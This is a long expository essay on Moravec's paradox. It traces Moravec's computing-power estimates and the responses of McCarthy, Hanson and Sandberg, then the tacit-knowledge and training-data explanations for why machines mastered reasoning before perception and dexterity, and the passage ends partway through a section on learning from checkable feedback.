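# Moravec's paradox and the habit of judging AI by what people find hard

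## What Moravec's paradox says and what "hard" means

Moravec's paradox is the observation that engineers automated many tasks people find hard, such as calculation and chess, well before tasks people do without effort, such as seeing, walking and handling objects. Machines still don't do some of these effortless tasks well. The paradox is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University.

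Chess is the usual illustration. The computer that beat the world champion in the 1990s chose the winning moves, but a person had to move the pieces for it. About twenty years later, the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go and needed the same help. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes both matches and adds that language models solve problems at the gold-medal level of the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot write down the answer with a pencil. Moravec had already described the gap at his own university in *The Universal Robot* (1991). Two desk-sized computers there played at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but any machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was complicated and unreliable at the time.

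Most writers quote a sentence from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which says that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult-level performance" on intelligence-test problems or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. *On logic and generative AI* (Gurevich and Blass, 2024) reprints the passage around it. Moravec had made much the same point in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), where he wrote that the tasks people do most naturally are the hardest to automate, and gave seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning as examples. Common sense is not a sensorimotor skill (one that joins perception to movement), so his observation was never only about robots.

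The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the shorter version in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This is easier to remember, but it is a much stronger claim. Moravec compared two groups of tasks and hedged with "comparatively". Taken literally, Pinker's line means that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and the reverse. That cannot be right, because adding two and three is easy for both, and neither can factor the product of two 300-digit primes. Pinker presumably meant it as a slogan, but it is what many people now have in mind when they refer to Moravec's paradox.

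### What early researchers expected

The first successes of AI came in subjects that students find difficult. Moravec recounts that by 1965 programs could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play checkers well. Educated people regarded these skills as marks of intelligence, so it seemed that abilities every child has would be easier to program. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

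The best-known example of this confidence is *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) dated 7 July. Seymour Papert proposed that the laboratory's summer workers build programs to divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects. In July the programs were to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with evenly coloured faces, against a plain background. In August they were to handle cigarette packs with writing on them, then tools and cups. The memo assigns the work to about ten named people.

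The memo's aim was "a significant part of a visual system", which is more modest than the popular story that MIT set out to solve vision in one summer. It fixes the plan only for the first phase, up to some point in July. Even so, its timetable allows only a few weeks to move from plain bricks to household objects against complex backgrounds. More than four years later, Minsky and Papert (1970), in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, were still asking the American defence department's research agency to fund work under the heading "The Vision Project".

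In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected television cameras and mechanical arms to their computers so that the reasoning programs could collect their own information. Moravec describes the result as a shock. The reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. He rated the robot programs well below a six-month-old child. In the passage that Gurevich and Blass reprint, he adds that some creators of the reasoning programs seemed to suspect that robotics attracted weaker minds. That suspicion makes sense only if they assumed that picking up a block is an easy problem.

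The gap was still there later in the decade. Moravec reported in the 1978 version of his earlier essay that a checkers program could occasionally beat champions, that a chess program had won the Minnesota Open in March 1977, and that an MIT system did symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people with experience in those fields. Machine vision at the time had reached the point where some programs could tell whether a screw was at the end of a shaft.

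### Three claims under one name

People who invoke Moravec's paradox may be making any of three claims. The ordering claim is that machines mastered many tasks that are hard for people before many that are easy for people. The causal claim explains this order. Moravec's own explanation was that evolution had a billion years to refine perception and movement but very little time to refine abstract thought. Others point to a shortage of data or to tacit knowledge, the know-how that people cannot put into rules. The judgement claim is that people who judge tasks by the effort they take humans will misjudge what machines can do.

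The judgement claim is aimed at what can be called human-difficulty projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for machines and what is easy for people is easy for machines. Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) lists this assumption among the field's persistent fallacies. It gives the example of machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought.

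Writers switch between the three claims without noticing because the stock examples seem to support all of them. But the claims are logically independent, as a few cases show.

Even if the ordering claim is true, the evolutionary explanation for it might be wrong. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox empirically and that it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. If he is right about the choice of problems, the dates in the history books can be correct even though evolution doesn't explain them. The ordering claim also doesn't imply that anybody misjudges machines. A roboticist who has watched grippers drop cups for ten years, for example, knows the pattern and allows for it.

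The causal claim can likewise be true where the ordering claim is false. Evolution may have made perception very hard to reproduce, but a society that spent its whole research budget on computer vision and nothing on board games would have had face recognition before a decent chess program, because the difference in funding would have outweighed the difference in difficulty.

The judgement claim does not depend on difficulty being reversed between people and machines. If a coin toss had settled which tasks machines mastered first, the effort a task takes people would carry no information about machines, and anyone who relied on it would be wrong about half the time. A weak positive relation would also leave plenty of room for error. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting institute Epoch AI, takes roughly this position in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He holds that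 human and machine difficulty correlate weakly at best, but he explicitly rejects the view that they are unrelated.

Each claim therefore needs different evidence. Dates and test scores are relevant to the ordering claim. Testing the causal claim requires varying the supposed cause, for instance by giving machines more computing power or more data on one sort of task and seeing whether the gap closes. Testing the judgement claim requires asking people what they expect of a machine and comparing their answers with what it does. A list of things that robots do badly cannot settle the judgement claim.

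### Ways of measuring difficulty

All three claims use the word "hard", which can refer to several different quantities. Human difficulty can mean the share of people who fail at a task, how long it takes, how much training it needs or how much effort it seems to require. Machine difficulty can mean how often a system succeeds, when a machine first succeeded, or how much computing power or data success requires.

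These measures often disagree. Hardly any healthy adult fails at walking, and it feels effortless, but infants need about a year before they begin and fall over for months afterwards. To illustrate felt effort, Gurevich and Blass cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who says that if you ask a friend on a comfortable walk to work out 23 × 78 in his head at once, he will almost certainly stop walking. The walk left him free to talk, but the multiplication takes all his attention. By felt effort, the multiplication is much harder than the walk, although it is the one a cheap calculator can do.

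Erdil suggests that in practice people judge difficulty by yet another measure, how far the best performers surpass the ordinary person. Chess looks hard because a grandmaster easily beats an amateur, and muscle control looks easy because nearly everyone has about the same amount of it. This measures how much people differ from one another, and it is not obvious why the same tasks should be hard for a machine. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is good at chess only by human standards, since with modern computers it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better.

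That is fair as a statement about the resources chess takes today, but chess was a hard problem if we judge by the date of first success. Programs were solving calculus problems by 1965, and no computer won a match against a reigning world champion until 1997. So even for chess, the paradox's main example, whether success came early or late depends on the comparison, and the resources required depend on the year.

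Multiplying two eight-digit numbers shows how far the measures can diverge on a single task. The school method breaks the problem into 64 single-digit products, which are written in eight rows and added. A child who knows the times tables and how to carry can do this with pencil and paper in some minutes, so the task requires little training. Without paper, almost everyone fails, because they have to hold dozens of intermediate digits in memory. At the first Mental Calculation World Cup, in 2004, contestants had fifteen minutes for ten such products, and the winner of the event, Alberto Coto of Spain, got eight right.

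How hard multiplication is for a machine depends first on which machine. Thomas de Colmar began manufacturing his arithmometer, a desk calculator that could do long multiplication, in 1851. If tasks are ranked by when a machine first did them, multiplication is therefore among the easiest. A modern processor multiplies two eight-digit numbers with a single instruction and gets the right answer every time.

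A language model, the kind of neural network that produces text in a chatbot, may do much worse at multiplication without a calculator. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that accuracy drops quickly as the numbers get longer and the carries accumulate. In a small demonstration in *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, a model got only one of three products right when multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit one. For 299 × 89, it gave 26,911 instead of 26,611. It got all three right once the prompt included the component skills and a worked example. Three problems are too few to establish a success rate, and the demonstration doesn't show how the strongest current models would do, but it does show that a machine's success can depend on how somebody phrases the request.

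Whether a task counts as hard can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports tests of multiplication in base 7, where numbers are written in sevens instead of tens. R1-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), solved 14 per cent of six-digit problems on the first attempt and 84 per cent within 32 attempts. The model can therefore usually do the task if someone can check its answers, but it usually fails if they have to rely on its first reply.

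Measuring difficulty by computing power gives a different result again. Base-7 multiplications in the same study took an average of 7,391 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model generates one after another. As a rule of thumb, a network performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 14-billion-parameter model would perform about 200 trillion operations to write an answer of that length. The chip it runs on could compute the same product in one instruction once the digits were converted to binary.

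### Jagged profiles

Researchers now call an AI system jagged if it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people would think similar or easier, as when it solves olympiad mathematics problems but gets a multiplication wrong. The economist Joshua Gans treats this unevenness as a problem for the user in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), and traces the term to two sources. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" after a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used "jagged intelligence" to mean uneven performance across tasks. Jaggedness is a weaker idea than the ordering claim, because it leaves open where the weak spots lie. They might be in tasks that people find effortless, as Moravec's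 examples would suggest, or they might follow no human pattern. Gans illustrates the problem for users with a bridge that alternates between safe two-metre spans and eight-metre spans that sag. The average span is five metres long, but a walker spends four fifths of the crossing on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span, but the walker still spends four fifths of the crossing on the weaker stretches.

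## The view that evolution and computing power explain the paradox

Moravec expected machines to be weakest where the human brain is strongest, because that is where they must match the most neural machinery. Moravec (2000) illustrates this with arithmetic in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. A person doing a long calculation gets through about one digit a second, even with tens of billions of neurons working on it. If a surgeon could rewire those neurons into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the patient would be a million times faster than the early computers. On this account, arithmetic feels hard because the brain is badly built for it, so a sum that exhausts a person may need very little computing.

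For hundreds of millions of years, animals that were better at finding food and escaping danger left more offspring, so people inherit an enormous amount of neural tissue for perception and movement. This tissue works in parallel and below awareness, which is why looking round a room takes people no effort. A robot needs a comparable amount of computing to do the same. Abstract reasoning is too recent for natural selection to have built much machinery for it, so early reasoning programs running on small computers could keep up with people.

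This view holds that natural selection explains why people misjudge a task's difficulty by how much effort it takes them, and that a shortage of computing power explains why early machines could reason but not see. The claim about computing power is easier to check because Moravec quantified it.

### The estimate of 1976

In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) argues that AI was like aviation before good engines. An aircraft without enough power for its weight is nearly impossible to design, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings afterwards. Moravec wanted AI researchers to start with crude programs that used a lot of computing power and make them efficient later. He also thought that intelligence could not be all that hard to build, since octopuses had evolved large brains and imaging eyes independently of vertebrates.

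To estimate how much computing power AI lacked, Moravec compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the mainframe most AI laboratories used in the 1970s. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated its signal as a million-pixel image. The eye can process about ten such images a second. The brain then applies many simple operations to each image, such as subtracting the local average brightness to make edges stand out. Moravec estimated that the visual cortex is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one such operation, so he assumed a thousand operations per image. At ten images a second, that makes 10,000 operations a second, each on a million-pixel image.

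A PDP-10 needed at least 10 seconds to apply one of these operations to a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, even with hand-optimized code. Such a picture has a sixteenth of a million pixels, so a million-pixel image would take 160 seconds. The visual system does 10,000 of these operations a second, which makes it 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, times as fast as the computer.

Moravec then divided this figure by about ten, because a general-purpose computer can skip operations that a particular part of the picture doesn't need. That left the visual system equivalent to roughly 100,000 PDP-10s. For the whole nervous system, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second, and compared the information they could generate with what a PDP-10 could. His figures give a ratio of four to five million, which he called about a million.

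Several of these steps are guesses. The figure of a thousand operations per image, for instance, depends on the cortex being as active as the retina throughout its thickness. But the gap is so large that the conclusion holds even if the estimates are badly wrong. If Moravec overestimated the visual system's computing power a hundredfold, a PDP-10 was still a thousand times too slow. In the 1978 version of his argument, Moravec complained that his colleagues had "swept under the rug" the possibility of such a shortage, partly because admitting it might make AI look impractical and cost them funding.

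### McCarthy's comments

John McCarthy, Moravec's doctoral adviser and one of the founders of AI, responded within weeks with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which begins by doubting Moravec's conclusions. He saw no guarantee that the AI ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the existing processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec was asking for. He also called "simply false" Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and merely too slow to run.

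He supported this with a calculation from Moravec's own numbers. If a PDP-10 takes 160 seconds to perform one operation on a million-pixel image, and full processing takes a thousand operations, it could process an image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. The newer KL-10 would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if brute force could solve vision, he should have been able to demonstrate it on a single picture.

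This is a good objection, because a slow computer running the right program would still produce the right answer eventually, and nobody had produced it at all. Moravec's best defence is that researchers find the right program by trying many wrong ones, and they can't try many if each picture takes two days. With a million times the power, the same run takes a sixth of a second. His essay does say that faster machines would let researchers compare competing schemes by experiment. On this account, researchers need computing power to discover the program as well as to run it, but anyone who makes this defence also concedes that the program was missing in 1976.

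McCarthy's position was about as open to doubt. He thought that the computers of the time, if programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. Nobody has since got a computer of that power to see as people do. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy did accept that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in computing power.

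### From the retina to the whole brain

In his 1976 essay, Moravec forecast that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a human brain in about ten years. By the mid-1980s that was clearly not going to happen, and he redid the calculation for *Mind Children*. This time he started from the retina, because physiologists knew what it does and robot-vision programs did something similar.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the later version of this calculation in full. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals whether there is an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, so a million detections take 100 million instructions. The retina repeats them about ten times a second, so matching it takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions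 of instructions per second). Moravec put the brain's volume at about 100,000 times the retina's, so he estimated the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. On the same scale, he rated a person's ability to calculate step by step at less than a millionth of a MIPS, which is under one instruction a second.

The forecasts changed a good deal over the years:

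| Forecast made | Instructions per second to match a brain | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million worth of processors | about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | a $1,000 computer | the 2020s |

Moravec's estimate rose tenfold between 1988 and 1998, mostly because he changed how he scaled up from the retina to the brain. He used the number of neurons in 1988 and volume in 1998, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

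Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to examine 200 million positions a second. A chess program on an ordinary computer spends about 16,000 instructions on each position, so it would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue. That is one thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. If so, the near-equal match supported the estimate.

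The check is weak, because nobody has measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain plays chess. If the brain's computing power were a billion MIPS, an efficiency of one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible. At most, the match is evidence that the brain's power isn't much less than 3 million MIPS, and only if Kasparov had to do as much computing as Deep Blue did.

Moravec had better evidence in the history of robot vision. With 1 MIPS, programs could track a white line. With 10 they could follow more complex patches of grey, and with 100 they could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a coarse three-dimensional sense of space, and 10,000 for finding objects in clutter. Some programs could already do this on a 10-MIPS machine, but they took about an hour. At 10,000 MIPS the same work would take a few seconds. McCarthy had asked for this kind of demonstration in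 1976, although it came about twenty years later and for a narrower problem than vision as a whole.

Moravec also attributed the slow progress of robots before 1990 to a lack of growth in the computing power available to AI programs. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he recounts that AI researchers worked on $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Computers became cheaper about as fast as budgets shrank, so for thirty years a typical AI program ran on about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power of each machine began to grow, and soon robots were driving across the country and programs were reading text and recognising speech.

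Computer chess avoided the stall in computing power because manufacturers lent it their best machines for the publicity. By Moravec's figures, beating the world champion took 30,000 times the computing power needed to follow a road, which complicates the paradox. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because following a road is only a small part of what a human driver does, and passable chess needs far less computing power than Deep Blue had. Still, chess at the highest level took a lot of computing power.

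### What the reviewers said

The journal published Moravec's 1998 paper with comments and his replies. In *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked what was supposed to drive progress. He pointed out that if it was the power of the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed itself up by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. He also suspected a selection effect. Moravec's examples of progress that kept pace with hardware were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, fields many AI researchers had avoided because they thought processor speed was the limit. They had gone into fields where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and faster hardware might not help with that.

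Moravec answered the question about firing researchers with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers have 100-MIPS workstations, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. The workstations become powerful enough in year 20. Firing half the researchers and spending the money on hardware brings this forward to year 19, and keeping only ten, each with a supercomputer, brings it forward to year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, since AI depends on much trial and error and some luck. Hanson replied that the model then needed to include the number of trials required and the cost of each. Moravec had already agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vast computing power, but he maintained that computing power determined the pace of progress in 1998.

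Moravec conceded less about the selection effect. He thought that McCarthy and the other pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to achieve intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought, because most human competence is unconscious. He added, however, that this competence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also supply the knowledge, Moravec mainly talked about trial and error and the money that a future robot industry would bring in.

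Anders Sandberg, another commentator, questioned the step from retina to brain because the retina is a thin, flat and highly specialised tissue that may not represent the rest. He proposed comparing the two by number of neurons instead of volume, which makes the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but a smaller ratio gives a lower estimate, so by his count the figure was too large. He then counted the signals that pass between groups of cells in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that one large neuron uses as much of the body's resources as two half its size and may do as much work.

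Sandberg's two methods give estimates between 1 million and 10 billion MIPS, a ten-thousandfold range. If computing power doubles every year, as Moravec then expected, an error that large moves the forecast date by only about thirteen years.

Włodzisław Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, objected that speed is only one necessary condition. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. Moravec asked in reply whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, and AI had been using machines a hundred million times too weak. This is a good argument that scale is necessary, but Duch had questioned only whether it is sufficient.

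### Rising water and robot insects

Moravec illustrates the theory with a landscape in which height stands for how good people are at a task. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the high peaks. Computing power is like water slowly flooding the land. Moravec wrote that the water had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier and had since reached the foothills, and he predicted that it would cover the peaks within another half century.

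Moravec's map implies that machines should master arithmetic first, then chess and proofs, and only much later walking, handling objects and dealing with people. They should master those last three at roughly the same time, since the same growth in computing power makes all of them possible. The prediction is weaker than it looks, because machines had already mastered arithmetic and partly mastered chess and proofs when Moravec drew the map in 1998, so only the last three skills could really test it.

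In 2000 Moravec added a timetable for robots that would repeat the evolution of vertebrates. The first generation would have the mental power of a lizard, about 5,000 MIPS, and would do almost any simple chore by around 2010. Later generations would learn like a mouse (100,000 MIPS), rehearse actions mentally like a monkey (5 million) and finally reason like a person (100 million). Abstract reasoning came last because he thought symbols mean nothing to a machine until it can connect them to the physical world.

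Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, also wanted to work up from simple animals, but he did not think he had to wait for faster computers. From the mid-1980s he built robots in layers. The lowest layer kept the robot from bumping into things, the next made it wander, and another made it explore. Each layer linked sensors to motors fairly directly, and no central program kept a map or made a plan. Genghis, a six-legged robot from the late 1980s, used this design to walk over rough ground with very modest processors.

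In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks made a bolder evolutionary argument than Moravec's. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, insects about 450 million years ago, and writing only about 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language and reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and react to the world.

Brooks's method worked well at the level of insects. The Roomba, a vacuum cleaner sold from 2002 by a company he had co-founded, got around a living room with simple reactive rules and no map. Moravec had expected household cleaners to need 1,000 MIPS and detailed three-dimensional maps. This success counts against his argument, since it shows that some useful movement needs hardly any computing power. Brooks's group also began a humanoid called Cog, but the method did not advance from insect-level to human-level abilities.

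### What arrived, and what computing power left out

The hardware came roughly on schedule. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, calls the 1988 forecast "remarkably accurate" in *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), a list of interview questions. Moravec's larger 1998 target was 100 trillion instructions a second for $1,000 in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched a graphics card, the RTX 5090, at $1,999 with a rated peak of about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. The comparison makes the forecast look somewhat better than it was, because a graphics card reaches its peak only on work that splits into thousands of identical pieces, while Moravec measured how fast computers run ordinary programs. Even so, the forecast was good, since it came within a small factor after twenty-seven years.

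According to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), which reports on a profile in New York magazine, Moravec says his 1988 prediction of human-level AI in 2028 is more or less on track. Dan Kagan-Kans, who wrote the profile, was more critical of Moravec's method. He called the brain estimate doubtful and noted that computing power had grown at irregular speeds since 1988, but he thought the emphasis on computing power was brilliant.

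Robots advanced more slowly than Moravec predicted. Personal computers had 1,000 MIPS in 2000, and at the growth rate he assumed, they would pass the lizard's 5,000 within three years. Yet a robot that could do almost any simple chore still did not exist in 2010. A lack of lizard-level hardware therefore does not explain why robots fell short in that decade.

Moravec was also wrong about the kind of program that would use the power. He told Sandberg in 1998 that methods more specialised than neural networks seemed much superior for robots. According to Infobae, he had expected advanced AI to consist of hand-designed modules and had regarded Geoffrey Hinton's neural-network research in the 1980s as a dead end. In 2026 he joked about how unlikely it had seemed that Hinton's "silly ideas" would pass the Turing test overnight. So McCarthy was right that the ideas of 1976 were not enough. But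 neural networks became impressive only when researchers could train them on very large computers, as Moravec's argument would lead one to expect.

His estimates also covered only the computing power needed to run a mind, but a neural network has to learn before it can run. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Moravec's brain-equivalent computer, at 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. At the same speed, a twenty-year-old's brain would have performed about 6 × 10²² operations, some 160 times fewer than the Act's threshold. Moravec foresaw part of this. In his 1998 paper, he suggested that factories might train robot programs on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than the robots' own computers and then copy the results, but he did not include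 this in his forecast.

Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, still defends the 1976 thesis. In *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025), he calls it the "Compute Theory of Everything" and treats Moravec's link between hardware and performance as one of the most consequential claims in the literature. He came to this view through computer vision. He had spent months at Oxford designing networks with built-in assumptions about images, and in early 2021 a simpler system trained with far more computing power outperformed them. He also cites Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit computation repeatedly outperform methods built on human knowledge.

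Albanie's experience is good evidence for Moravec because it comes from vision, the field where the 1976 estimate started. But it doesn't isolate the effect of computing power, since larger training runs usually also use more examples. *The Compute Theory of Everything* also doesn't explain the order in which machines succeed at different tasks, because it predicts that they will improve but not at what. A 2026 blog post with the same title, which quotes Albanie's essay at length, argues that computing power is necessary but not sufficient, because large language models are a limited architecture.

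The theory does worst at explaining the order in which machines gained human abilities. Fluent conversation is a large part of social interaction, which Moravec placed among the abilities machines would reach last, yet language models achieved it without bodies and mostly by learning from text. Physical abilities have not advanced together either. In April 2026, The World (2026) reported that a humanoid robot had won a half-marathon in Beijing and that a robotic arm had beaten table-tennis champions. But Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* that robots are very good at locomotion and acrobatics but not close to people in dexterity. A robotics laboratory can rent the same processors that train language models, although a robot may need an onboard computer or respond with a delay. A shortage of computing power is therefore unlikely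 to explain why robots' dexterity lags so far behind language models' conversation.

### Why the age of a skill says little about its cost

Brooks's inference from age to difficulty, and the popular version of Moravec's, assume that a skill that took evolution a long time must take a lot of computing. McCarthy saw one problem with this in 1976, when he remarked that evolution had apparently spent most of its two billion years at the lower levels, perhaps before sexual reproduction. The time before an ability appeared includes long stretches when nothing relevant to it was happening.

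Old skills also differ enormously in how many neurons they need. In a 1976 essay, Moravec estimated that about a thousand neurons are enough for slow animals such as slugs and worms, a million for the fast but stereotyped behaviour of a bee, and a billion for vision that forms images. Crawling and seeing are both ancient, but by these estimates seeing takes a million times as many neurons. Steering towards light is older still, since bacteria do something like it. Around 1950 William Grey Walter, a psychologist in Bristol, built a robot "tortoise" that steered towards light using two vacuum-tube amplifiers.

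A long evolutionary history can even reduce the computing a skill needs, because surplus neurons use energy and natural selection tends to remove them. Moravec observed that the circuits biologists had traced were efficient and clever, and he conceded to Sandberg that the retina might be more highly perfected than most neural tissue. A long history does suggest that people are very good at the skill, so a machine has to perform well before anyone calls it equal. But an engineer can infer little from that history about how much computing the machine will need.

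Language is the clearest counterexample, because it is a recent skill that turned out to need a great deal of computation. Our ancestors walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before anyone spoke, so if older skills needed more computation, talking should have been far easier to mechanise than walking. But two-legged robots were walking by the end of the 1990s, and a machine that could converse fluently on almost any subject arrived only in the 2020s, after training runs that used more computing power than almost any earlier engineering project.

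## The view that missing data and feedback explain the paradox

If computing power doesn't explain why language models learned to converse before robots could handle household objects, the available training material might. The argument has three steps. People cannot state the rules they follow when they see, grasp or keep their balance, so programmers could not write those rules into a machine. Machines that learn from examples don't need the rules, but people have recorded far more of their writing than of their hand movements. Where a computer can easily check an attempt, a machine can practise until it is better than its examples.

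### Skills that nobody can put into rules

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, ran into the first problem in the late 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert wanted a robot with a mechanical hand and a television camera to build towers from children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky recalls that this took several years and hundreds of small programs. They had trouble even keeping the robot from reusing blocks that were already part of the tower. People would call avoiding this mistake common sense, but nobody knows exactly how they do it. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best".

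The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made a similar observation in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called such know-how tacit knowledge. The economist David Autor applied the idea to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Somebody has to understand the steps of a task before a programmer can write them into a conventional program, but people break an egg over a bowl, recognise a bird at a glance or write a persuasive paragraph without knowing how they do it. Autor called this obstacle to automation Polanyi's paradox.

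Autor prefers the name "Polanyi's paradox" to "Moravec's paradox" because he thinks it explains both why formal reasoning is easy to program and why perception and movement are hard. People invented arithmetic and logic as explicit methods for formal problems, so a programmer can copy the rules from a textbook. Sight and balance evolved, so a programmer would have to reverse-engineer them. If Autor is right, the faster computers that Moravec wanted would not have helped Minsky much, since he still wouldn't have known how to program them.

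Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the surroundings so that a machine doesn't need the skill. Autor describes warehouses where robots made by Kiva Systems carried whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who picked out the goods, so the robots didn't need dexterity. He also says that Google's self-driving car of the time relied on hand-made maps and handed control to a person when the road didn't match the maps.

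### Learning from recorded examples

Machine learning is the other way to get around Polanyi's paradox. Autor's example is recognising a chair. If a programmer requires legs, arms, a seat and a back, the program will miss stools. If the programmer makes the back optional, the program will accept some tables. A learning program doesn't need a definition of a chair. Someone must supply it with many labelled pictures, from which it works out statistically which features go with the label "chair".

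Autor was unsure how far this would go. A chair is made for sitting on, and he doubted that a program could infer that purpose from pictures, however many it had. A traffic cone looks a little like a chair, but a person who considers human anatomy can tell that it would make a poor seat.

His list of tacit skills is now a useful test because he compiled it before anyone knew which ones machines would learn. Phone apps now identify birds from photographs, and language models write persuasive paragraphs, but robots still have trouble breaking eggs and organising closets in unfamiliar homes. The supply of examples explains this difference better than tacitness alone, since people can't state the rules for any of these skills. The web holds millions of labelled bird pictures and an enormous amount of persuasive prose, but very few records of how hard a hand should press on an eggshell.

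Physical Intelligence argues that Moravec's paradox in robotics is a matter of "data sparsity". Nobody posts instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody could put it into words. Video helps only partly, because it shows where the hand goes but not the forces in the fingers. The company has an interest in this diagnosis, since it promotes the idea that large robot datasets will close the gap. Its own robot trials do support the diagnosis, since a model without large-scale robot training completed none of the tasks.

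### Learning from attempts that a computer can check

A machine trained only on examples tends to be about as good as the people who made them. Reinforcement learning can improve it further. The machine tries a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely.

Suppose a language model writes 64 attempts at a proof and the checker accepts four. If an accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, the average is 4/64, or about 0.06. One common method subtracts this average from each score, which leaves about +0.94 for each accepted proof and −0.06 for each rejected one. Training then makes the model more likely to write the accepted proofs and slightly less likely to write the rejected ones. If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

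The signal has to be quick and easy to produce because the method needs so many attempts. In mathematics, it can come from a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In programming, a computer can run the code against tests. In a board game, the rules determine who won. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days.

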